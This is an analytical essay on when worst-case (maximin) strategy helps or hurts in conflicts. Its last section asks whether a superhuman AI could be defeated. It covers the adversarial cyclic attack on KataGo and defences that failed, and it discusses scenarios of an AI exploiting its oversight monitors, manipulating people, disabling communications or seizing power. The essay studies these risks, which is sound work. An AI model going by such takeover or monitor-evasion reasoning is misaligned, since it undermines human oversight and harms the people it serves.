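In Piche and colleagues' experiments, language models trained against each other with ordinary reinforcement learning similarly drifted towards constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The Advantage Alignment method averaged 1 point a round without its reciprocity term and 2.96 with it.

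The same problem arises when one early move sets the course of a conflict. If a country's first attack starts a war, its record from then on consists mostly of enemy attacks. Fighting back may be the best fixed response to those attacks, so the country could have little regret about a war it didn't have to start.

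## Does guarding against the worst case make winning harder in open-ended conflict?

Guarding against the worst case can make winning harder, depending on the opponent and on what counts as winning. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the usual argument for caution, that a maximin strategy guarantees the game value and a competent opponent never allows more.

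This argument can fail in three ways. The opponent may make mistakes, the two sides may share some interests, or the player may guard against something the opponent can't or wouldn't do, which makes the guarantee lower than it needs to be. Open-ended conflicts can have all three problems, while heads-up poker mainly has the first, and a player there can win more by accepting a limited risk.

### Opponents who make mistakes

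Security patrols are a well-studied example. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a randomised schedule, and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. ARMOR, the airport checkpoint program, uses a game of this kind. A defender can't be sure the attacker has been watching, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that this often doesn't matter, because in a broad class of security games the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker has seen nothing.

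Both calculations assume that the attacker always picks the best target. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a common alternative, quantal response, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. If target *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to the attacker on average, the probability of an attack on it is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

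When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. A later version, SUQR, replaces the average payoff with a subjective score for each target and predicts people's choices more accurately.

Another model assumes that the attacker has an anchoring bias. The attacker starts by supposing that the defender is equally likely to be anywhere, and only partly corrects this after watching the defender.

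The earlier example of the security analyst with two servers shows how much these differences matter. The company again loses 1 from a break-in on the first server and 4 from a break-in on the second, and the attacker gains the same amount. The table gives the company's average loss. The anchored attacker's estimate of how often the analyst watches the second server is halfway between 50 per cent and the true figure.

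| Attacker | Second server watched 80% of the time | 93% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best target | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Chooses at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Anchored | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0 |

The maximin plan, in the first column, loses 0.8 against every attacker, so it gains nothing from their mistakes. Against the anchored attacker, the analyst could avoid all losses by always watching the second server, because that attacker underestimates how often the analyst watches it and keeps attacking it. If the attacker is perfect, this plan loses only 0.2 more than the maximin plan. Against the quantal-response attacker, the best plan loses 0.09 less than the maximin plan but risks losing 0.13 more if the attacker is perfect. How much the analyst gives up by being cautious therefore depends heavily on the kind of mistake the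 opponent makes.

Experiments with people suggest that such mistakes are worth exploiting. In 2009, Pita, Jain and colleagues asked people to play the attacker after observing the defender's strategy a limited number of times. Of the several defender strategies they compared, the one that allowed for anchoring bias did best, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*.

But volunteers in an experiment may not behave like real attackers. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* notes that researchers fit SUQR to people in general because they have too little data on any one person. That may be adequate for crimes that many people commit often, but a single planned attack on an airport may come from someone unlike the average volunteer. Li and colleagues add that opponents' behaviour can change over time, as when poachers hunt differently from one season to the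 next. Airport attacks are also rare, so years without one would be weak evidence about which patrol schedule is better.

### Planning on what the enemy can do

Military planners have long argued over a similar choice. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) discusses the American doctrine that a commander should choose the course of action that promises the most success given what the enemy can do. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and compared it to von Neumann's theory. A commander who follows it plans for the enemy's capabilities instead of guessing the enemy's intentions, much as a maximin player prepares for any legal move.

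The Battle of the Bismarck Sea is one of his examples. In early 1943, a Japanese convoy was due to sail from Rabaul, on New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could pass north or south of the island. George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had to decide where to concentrate his search. The table gives the expected number of days of bombing.

| Kenney's search | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
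|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 |
| South | 1 | 3 |

Searching north guarantees two days of bombing, while searching south guarantees only one. The northern route is never worse for the Japanese, since they face two days of bombing on either route if the search is in the north, and one day instead of three if it is in the south. Both sides chose north, and neither could have gained by switching alone, so their choices were an equilibrium without any randomising.

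Kenney could have lost very little by being cautious here. If the convoy sailed south with probability *s*, searching south would give an average of 1 + 2*s* days, which is more than two only if *s* is above 1/2. Even then, he could gain at most one day, and only if the Japanese chose a route that was never better for them.

Kenney may not have been choosing cautiously. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* reports that facts revealed long after Haywood wrote his paper bear on its core. *Intelligence in the Southwest Pacific Campaign* (Oleson, 2023) recounts that Allied codebreakers had warned of the convoy on 19 February, and *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) says that the intercepts revealed its origin, destination and date. Kenney then used air patrols to find such convoys without giving away that the Allies were reading Japanese messages.

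None of this shows that Kenney knew the route, but if he did, he was planning on the enemy's intentions. His choice to search north doesn't show whether he was doing that or guarding against the worst case, because searching north is both the maximin strategy and the best response to a convoy that sails north. The battle is therefore poor evidence that guarding against the worst case wins wars.

The payoffs are also open to question. Haywood first worked on the subject as a student in 1950, seven years after the battle. Counting days of bombing also treats every day as equally valuable. In January, repeated air attacks on a similar convoy had sunk only two transports, and a third of the reinforcements reached Lae. By March, the Allies had more heavily armed bombers and had learned to skip bombs into the sides of ships. They sank all eight transports and four destroyers, and only about 1,000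 of the 6,912 soldiers reached Lae. A day of bombing was worth much more in March than in January.

Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, tries to assign payoffs more systematically. In his main example, two Russian armies threaten German East Prussia in 1914, and the Germans choose among four plans and the Russians among six. He ranks the 24 combinations of plans from 1, the worst for Germany, to 24, the best.

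| German plan | Worst rank | Best rank |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 2 | 24 |
| Attack in the south | 1 | 17 |
| Defend in place | 4 | 14 |
| Withdraw to the Vistula and defend | 9 | 21 |

The cautious choice is to withdraw. Allowing for secrecy and deception, Cantwell's computer program recommends withdrawing 92.3 per cent of the time and attacking in the north the rest of the time. The calculation treats the ranks as amounts, as if the step from 1 to 2 mattered as much as the step from 23 to 24.

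The Germans actually attacked in the south and destroyed the Russian Second Army at Tannenberg. Cantwell's table ranks that attack below a withdrawal against all six Russian plans, so no prediction of the Russian plan could have justified it. Cantwell mentions historians who attribute the German success to the Russians' failure to press their advantage in the north. Either the six plans did not include this mistake, or the ranks were wrong. The ranks also leave out politics, although Cantwell acknowledges that political pressure made a withdrawal extremely undesirable.

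Cantwell identifies a more general problem with planning on capabilities. A commander seldom has enough forces to cover everything the enemy might do and still concentrate an overwhelming force anywhere. Marine Corps Gazette's *On Intelligence Part I* (2020) illustrates this with the Blotto game. A commander who splits 99 units evenly across three fronts loses two fronts to an enemy with only 68 units who puts 34 on each of those two and none on the third. Covering everything guarantees victory only against a much weaker enemy. The same even split wins all three fronts against an enemy with 32 units, however that enemy divides them.

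### Being cautious at every step

Commanders usually make new decisions as a conflict develops, and recalculating the worst case each time can produce a worse overall plan. In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) use examples to question whether players in zero-sum games should always follow their minimax strategies. In *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Ponssard (1974) restates their argument with a small poker game.

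The first player receives a high or low card with equal probability and may drop out at no cost or raise. If the first player raises, the second player can fold and lose 1. If the second player calls instead, they lose 3 to a high card and win 2 from a low one. (The full game has a smaller raise as well, which the first player never uses in equilibrium.)

The second player's best plan is to fold two thirds of the time and call one third of the time. A high card then wins 5/3 on average by raising, and a low card wins nothing, so the second player loses at most 5/6 a hand.

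Suppose the first player has just raised, and the second player works out the worst case again. Folding loses exactly 1, while following the original plan could lose 5/3, because the first player may raise only with high cards. Folding therefore looks safer after every raise. But if the first player knows that the second player always folds, the first player can raise with every card and win 1 per hand, which is more than 5/6.

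Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the second player has to allow before the deal for hands on which the opponent would bluff, while the worst case after the raise is an opponent who never bluffs. A player who considers only that case gives the opponent a reason to bluff. A government that chooses the safest response to each threat separately could make the same mistake and encourage more threats.

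### When both sides can gain

Caution can do more harm when both sides could gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing, so the maximin strategy is to defect. Two cautious players therefore earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player who maximises their own payoff will defect just as one who guards against the worst case will, because defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) notes that players can do better than maximin in some games that are not zero-sum, but only through restraint and cooperation. Repetition gives players a reason for restraint, because each can respond to what the other did before.

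The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which the opponent in the earlier example used. It cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match. The scores stay level until the opponent defects, which earns the opponent 5 points and tit-for-tat none. Tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates again, which wins the 5 points back. So it always finishes level or exactly 5 points behind.

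Yet tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and the highest total score won. A small example shows how. Suppose ten players each play 100 rounds against every other player, and two use tit-for-tat while eight always defect. Each tit-for-tat player earns 300 points from its match with the other and 99 from each match with a defector, for a total of 1,092. Each defector earns 104 from each match with a tit-for-tat player and 100 from each match with another defector, for a total of 908, so the tit-for-tat players finish first without outscoring an opponent in any match.

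If only one of the ten players used tit-for-tat, it would come last, with 891 points to each defector's 904, because it would have nobody to cooperate with. The result also depends on the scoring. If the tournament counted matches won instead of points, the defectors would come first.

A country that wants to be prosperous is in the first kind of tournament, while one that only wants to be stronger than its rival is in the second, because the game becomes zero-sum if each side cares only about the difference between their payoffs. Defecting then guarantees that a country does at least as well as its rival, and no strategy guarantees more. Mutual cooperation also leaves the two sides even, so such a country gains nothing from restraint.

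Maximin can be the better choice even when the players' interests overlap. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) gives several games in which cautious players do better than players who follow an equilibrium. In the game below, each player chooses x, y or z without randomising. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

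| Player's choice | Other chooses x | Other chooses y | Other chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose y and get 5 each. The cautious choice is z, which guarantees at least 4, and two cautious players get 6 each. If a cautious player meets someone who chooses y, the cautious player gets 4 and the other gets 3. Even if a player knows the opponent will choose z and picks the best response, x, that player gets only 7, while the cautious player gets 8.

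Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games in which two cautious players both do better than in any equilibrium exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three. They also prove that most of these games keep this property when the payoffs change slightly. No such game exists when each player has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem doesn't show how often real disputes have this form. Among symmetric three-action games with ranked outcomes, the researchers found that neither rule was better on balance.

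In some games, a cautious player gives up nothing compared with equilibrium play. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) discusses an example based on Aumann and Maschler's paper. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| First player's choice | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses a 75% of the time and averages 3, while the second chooses each action half the time and averages 4. But the first player's equilibrium strategy averages only 2 if the second player always chooses b. The first player can guarantee an average of 3 by choosing a and b equally often, and the second can guarantee an average of 4 by choosing a 25% of the time. The economist John Harsanyi recommended these maximin strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler were less sure, but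 thought maximin seemed preferable.

### Worst cases that the opponent won't or can't cause

Ismail then adds one move that makes caution a poor choice in this game. Either player may now play a "trick", which earns that player nothing and makes the other lose a small amount, say 0.01, unless the other plays the trick too. The trick is a bad move for anyone who expects the other player to keep to the original game. But the first player's old strategy now guarantees only −0.01, while the trick guarantees zero. A maximin player therefore plays the trick, giving up an average of 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. This would make sense only if the opponent played the trick more than about 99.7 per cent of the time.

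Ismail's solution keeps the worst-case rule, but each player considers a possible agreement and guards only against departures from it that would benefit the other player. The second player would give up 4 by playing the trick, so the first player can ignore it. This restores the old strategies and their payoffs of 3 and 4. The solution requires each player to know what the other wants, and it offers no protection against someone who would accept a loss to do harm.

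A plan can also guard against more than the opponent is able to do. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim used the term "the price of robustness" for the performance a plan gives up to be protected against uncertainty. In their method, the planner decides how many uncertain quantities could take their worst values together and protects the plan against any combination of that many, rather than assuming that everything goes wrong at once.

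For example, suppose an army depends on 20 convoys, each of which delivers 10 tonnes, or 5 if the enemy intercepts it. If the army plans for all 20 to be intercepted, it can count on 100 tonnes. If it plans for eight interceptions, it can count on 160. If each convoy independently had a 20 per cent chance of interception, the enemy would intercept more than eight only about 1 per cent of the time, and avoiding that risk would mean planning on 60 tonnes less.

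In a conflict, however, the interceptions may not be independent. An enemy who knew that the army had planned for eight interceptions would try to make nine. The right limit depends on how many attacks the enemy can mount. If the enemy has only enough aircraft for eight, planning for 20 wastes 60 tonnes. If it has enough for 12, a plan for eight may fail.

Intelligence can narrow the worst case in the same way. Suppose a commander in the Blotto game wants to be certain of winning at least two of three fronts against an enemy with 100 units. Without any information about where the enemy's units are, the commander needs 152 units, divided as 50, 51 and 51, so that the enemy can't match any two of these forces at once. In an example from Marine Corps Gazette, the commander knows only that the enemy has between 60 and 80 units on the first front and between 10 and 30 on each of the others. The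 commander can then be certain of winning two fronts with 62 units, by leaving the first front empty and sending 31 to each of the others, however the enemy's units are divided within those ranges.

The saving depends on accurate intelligence. If the enemy has used deception and actually has 34 units on each of the last two fronts, the smaller force loses both. Haywood cited Pearl Harbor as an example of too little caution. American plans had not allowed for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii, and he argued that planning for enemy capabilities would have led to better defences.

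### Losing little and winning

A strategy that limits losses may never win, even if the planner has identified the right opponent and the right dangers. Suppose a weaker side can either accept a small defeat or take a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of victory and a 70 per cent chance of ruin. If it always chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, it will accept the small defeat.

A maximin strategy in the game-theoretic sense wouldn't necessarily do this. It allows for the worst the opponent can do, but it averages over luck. If victory counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the gamble guarantees an average of 0.3 and the small defeat guarantees 0, so the maximin strategy is to gamble. If the side also cares how badly it loses, the answer depends on the payoffs. When victory is worth *V*, the small defeat costs 1 and ruin costs 10, the gamble is better only if

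$$0.3V-0.7\times 10\;>\;-1$$

or in other words if *V* is more than 20. Two advisers who agree about every probability and every enemy option can therefore still disagree about whether to fight, because one of them values victory more highly.

The 30 per cent must also hold whatever the opponent does. In the Blotto game, a commander with 68 units can beat one with 99 by concentrating on two fronts, but only if the stronger side spreads out. If the stronger side expects this and sends 1, 49 and 49, it wins all three fronts. A gamble that relies on surprise is a bet that the opponent will make a mistake, and it may be much less likely to succeed against an opponent who has considered it.

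In other conflicts, caution is the way to win. Suppose a country will win a war if it can hold out for 20 months, after which the enemy will run out of supplies. A bold plan gains more territory each month but carries a 5 per cent monthly risk of total collapse. A cautious plan gains no territory and carries a risk of 0.5 per cent. If the risks are independent from month to month, the country's chances of lasting 20 months are

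$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.995^{20}\approx 0.90$$

The bold plan may look better in almost every month, since it usually gains ground and rarely fails. But one collapse loses the war, however much territory the country gained earlier. Even if the bold plan could force the enemy to surrender after two months, the country's chance of surviving that long would be 0.9025, slightly less than its chance of surviving 20 months with the cautious plan.

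## What follows for whether a superhuman AI could be beaten?

People draw opposite conclusions from the success of game-playing programs. Some conclude that no human plan could defeat an AI far better than people at strategy. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, takes this view of Go. Before a match in July 2026, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

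The argument for the opposite conclusion is that researchers keep finding flaws in strong programs. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that even very advanced AI will probably be exploitable. If so, people might find a weakness and use it to win, although FAR.AI treats exploitability mainly as a danger.

Both arguments are missing a step. A program can beat every opponent it has met and still lose to a strategy nobody has tried. But even if such a strategy exists, opponents may not find it before the contest is over. The best evidence on both points comes from Go, where researchers have directly attacked a superhuman program.

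### How exploiters beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program by David Wu. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any professional. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search by the number of steps it takes for each move, called visits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze the strongest version of KataGo and trained exploiters against it. Each exploiter started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The exploiters trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against later versions that were allowed more search.

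The first exploiter won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the exploiter end the game while ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second exploiter against the repaired version of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. This exploiter won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the exploiter still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

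The second exploiter uses a "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The exploiter is otherwise a poor player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the exploiter, as in rock-paper-scissors.

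A perfect player who alternates colours wins at least half the time against anyone. KataGo won less than 3 per cent of its games against the exploiter. If we measure exploitability as a lost chance of winning, KataGo's was at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5 at that setting.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the exploiter's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other top programs.

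People can beat a superhuman Go program in an even game, though not by playing Go well in the usual sense. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before a machine found it by training against a frozen copy of the program.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The old exploiter soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

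In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, KataGo and an exploiter took turns training against each other for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the work, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity. In the other, the researchers trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness.

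| Target | Visits per move | Games the exploiter won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same version | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against exploiters | 65,536 | 42% |
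| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The exploiters and the amounts of search differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The vision transformer was also a weaker player. With half as much search as in the table, it played at about the level of the best humans.

Each defence worked against attacks that the program had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier exploiters, but it still lost to newly trained ones. Most of these used variations on the same cyclic attack, which human players considered minor and found about equally easy to defend against. One exploiter used a different attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version 91 per cent of the time at 512 visits, but was less successful when KataGo searched more.

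The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. The exploiter that won 42 per cent of games after the nine rounds needed 26 per cent as much computing power as the defended KataGo had used. Another needed less than 5 per cent as much and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but a version of it won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many more kinds of attack might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest programs that adapt while an attacker is still learning.

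They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules are simple and an attacker has few legal moves. That seems likely for a program that follows a fixed strategy without human help. But a real system may also have people watching it who can switch it off or repair it, and KataGo had no such oversight during a game.

### Would more advanced AI still be exploitable?

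FAR.AI bases its broader claim on more than Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that, as far as its authors know, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task has withstood a well-resourced attack. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that researchers will make AI robust before it becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45 per cent chance that they will succeed only afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never will. On these estimates, the first AI systems that powerful have an 80 per cent chance of being exploitable.

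The estimates are subjective and use a lenient standard. A system counts as robust if attackers can't in practice exploit it to cause a catastrophe. It would pass even if attackers could always trick it into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade, so an AI that meets this standard could still have weaknesses that help its opponents.

Cryptography is a precedent for defenders eventually succeeding, as FAR.AI acknowledges. Codebreakers defeated new ciphers for many decades, and they broke the American standard of 1975 in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny and still seems secure in practice. Some games also allow nearly perfect defence, as Cepheus shows in limit hold'em. A long record of successful attacks makes another one likely, but doesn't prove that one will always be possible.

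Exploitable AI wouldn't necessarily be good for people, either. Many plans for controlling an advanced AI rely on other AI systems to score its behaviour or check it for problems, and FAR.AI worries mainly that the advanced AI will exploit those systems. Whoever finds a weakness first benefits from it, and that could be another AI or a hostile government.

### What happened in Dota 2 and StarCraft 2

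Brown and Sandholm's remark that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 programs is harder to check. They suggest the programs may have been beatable because their training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They treat Dota 2 as a two-player zero-sum game, even though it has five players on each side, because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely.

The published Dota 2 results support only a weak version of the remark. The program OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Its developers then opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

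Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins for the program. The program won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent. Only 29 teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses, so at least one team won more than once. That fits Brown and Sandholm's remark, but the totals don't show whether those teams had found a repeatable method or whether people won more often over time.

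An earlier version of OpenAI Five had lost at a major tournament, The International 8, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). In that case, the program came back stronger. Its developers kept retraining it, and moved it to a new version of the game only eight days before it beat the champions. The program played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 characters, so people couldn't try many of the strategies that the full game allows.

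For StarCraft 2, Brown and Sandholm cite only the announcement of DeepMind's AlphaStar and don't report how often people later beat it. In 2023 FAR.AI noted that nobody had released an open copy of such a program, which makes it hard for outsiders to attack it as they did KataGo. The remark about both games is plausible, but KataGo is much stronger evidence that a superhuman program can have a weakness that people can repeatedly exploit.

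### What the attackers had that a side in a conflict might not

The exploiters that beat KataGo trained under unusually good conditions. The table compares those conditions with what people might have in a conflict with an AI, and with what an AI might have against people.

| Condition | Exploiters in Go | People against an AI | An AI against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent that doesn't change | Yes | Only while nobody updates the AI and it doesn't learn | No, though some habits and official procedures change slowly |
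| A copy to practise on | Yes | If people hold a copy of the AI or something similar | No, only records of people's behaviour and imitations of it |
| Unlimited rematches | Yes | In small, repeated contests, but not in a war | In small, repeated contests, but not in a war |
| A clear score | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A fixed board | Yes | No | No |

Access to a copy of the AI may be the condition that people are most likely to meet. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get the access they used whenever it can run the program, as with open-source or commercial software. A company whose AI got out of control might still have the original and could look for weaknesses in a simulator. A similar system might also be enough. The exploiter trained on KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not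 trained against. A Go player at FAR.AI needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the attack and beat Leela Zero frequently.

But the opponent may fix its weaknesses. Libratus repaired its own strategy overnight, and KataGo's developer blocked the first cyclic attack with little extra training. A human side that found a weakness might have to wait for a decisive moment to exploit it, because doing so would reveal it. However, copies of one AI would probably share a weakness, so a method that worked against one could work against all of them.

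An AI can't keep a person unchanged or replay the same conversation with them. People also differ from each other and can warn each other. Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack once somebody explains it. Still, people have serious weaknesses. FAR.AI gives the example of cults, whose members have lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. An AI that talked with millions of people would also have many chances to learn what persuades them.

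Rematches matter most when failure is cheap. Suppose each attempt to exploit an opponent succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to final defeat with probability *q*. If the attempts are independent and can continue indefinitely, the chance of succeeding before being defeated is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent and failure does no harm, repeated attempts are certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten is fatal, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9 per cent, and if every failure is fatal, it is 1 per cent. KataGo's attackers could lose as many training games as they could pay for. A government testing a plan against a hostile AI might get only one attempt, as might an AI planning to seize power.

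The game itself may also change in ways that hurt either side. An attacker who can change it doesn't need to find a weakness in how its opponent plays. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small games through self-play, including Kuhn poker and versions of Leduc hold'em, against an attacker that could remove some of their legal moves. In the Leduc games, a targeted attack had 2.2 times the effect of removing moves at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times when it had 5,531. Further training didn't help the programs recover. In a real conflict, people might similarly cut an AI off from its computers, and an AI might disable communications.

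### Starting from a lost position

Even a flawless AI can lose if it starts too far behind, as the writer Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. Hoel isn't a practised chess player, but he says he could easily beat an AI a hundred times smarter than people if it had only a king and pawns. He thinks a strong StarCraft player could probably beat such an AI if it had to start 30 seconds late.

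Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent must defeat every nation with whatever it has at the start. He argues that no strategy wins consistently, because the world is too chaotic to predict and humanity has far more resources.

The chess example is sound, but the rest depends on how large a lead people need. Shin's match against KataGo in July 2026 gives some idea of the lead needed in Go. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and won the best-of-three series 2–1. He chose two because he expected three to give him the advantage. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

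Other conditions helped him. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had studied KataGo for months. But in practice games he had never beaten an AI of similar strength, even with two extra stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. After the match he said he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently.

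A player can lose a winning position, as Shin did in the first game. KataGo's second move was unconventional, and Shin estimated that it lost the program about a point. But Son reports that it also made Shin's preparation useless, and Shin eventually resigned. In the second game, he followed a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He won by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

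Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was that it didn't take desperate risks when behind. A player that assumes perfect replies and counts only wins and losses has no reason to take them, because every move in a lost position loses and so none looks better than another. To choose the move most likely to confuse a human, a program must be able to predict, at least roughly, the mistakes people make. An AI that could predict those mistakes better than KataGo can might therefore recover from positions that KataGo would lose.

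A Go expert gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap, which should have been decisive, and still won by exploiting a blind spot in its play. Humanity's lead in numbers and resources is similarly safe only if people have no comparable blind spot.

An open-ended contest also lets a side improve its position before the fight begins. One reader of Hoel's essay argues in a comment that people are more likely to hand over control voluntarily than to lose it to an AI that breaks out and builds an army. If they let AI make more and more decisions because it makes them well, they may become as dependent on it as they now are on electricity. In a conflict, they would then be like a chess player with only a king and pawns. Another commenter points out that an AI wouldn't have to predict a chaotic world if its plan worked however events turned out.

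The second commenter nevertheless doubts that an AI would bother to conquer the world, since finding a safe niche would be easier and less risky. The commenter notes that Alexander and Genghis Khan, who came close to conquering the world they knew, began with vast resources. Before a conflict, people can also limit what an AI controls, keep the means to shut it down and practise against copies of it. Hoel's argument is strongest while people still have a large lead and are watching for attempts to reduce it.

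### What each argument can claim

Superhuman results justify expecting an AI to win an even contest against people who play in the usual way, but they don't show that it is unbeatable. Showing that would require an upper limit on how much any opponent could gain against it. Nobody has such a limit even for KataGo, and it may not be defined in an open-ended conflict.

Past successful attacks give good reason to expect that a fixed AI built with current methods would have serious weaknesses. A claim that people would win would also need evidence that they could find a weakness in time, use it before the AI changed, survive their failed attempts, and start from a position where they could still win.
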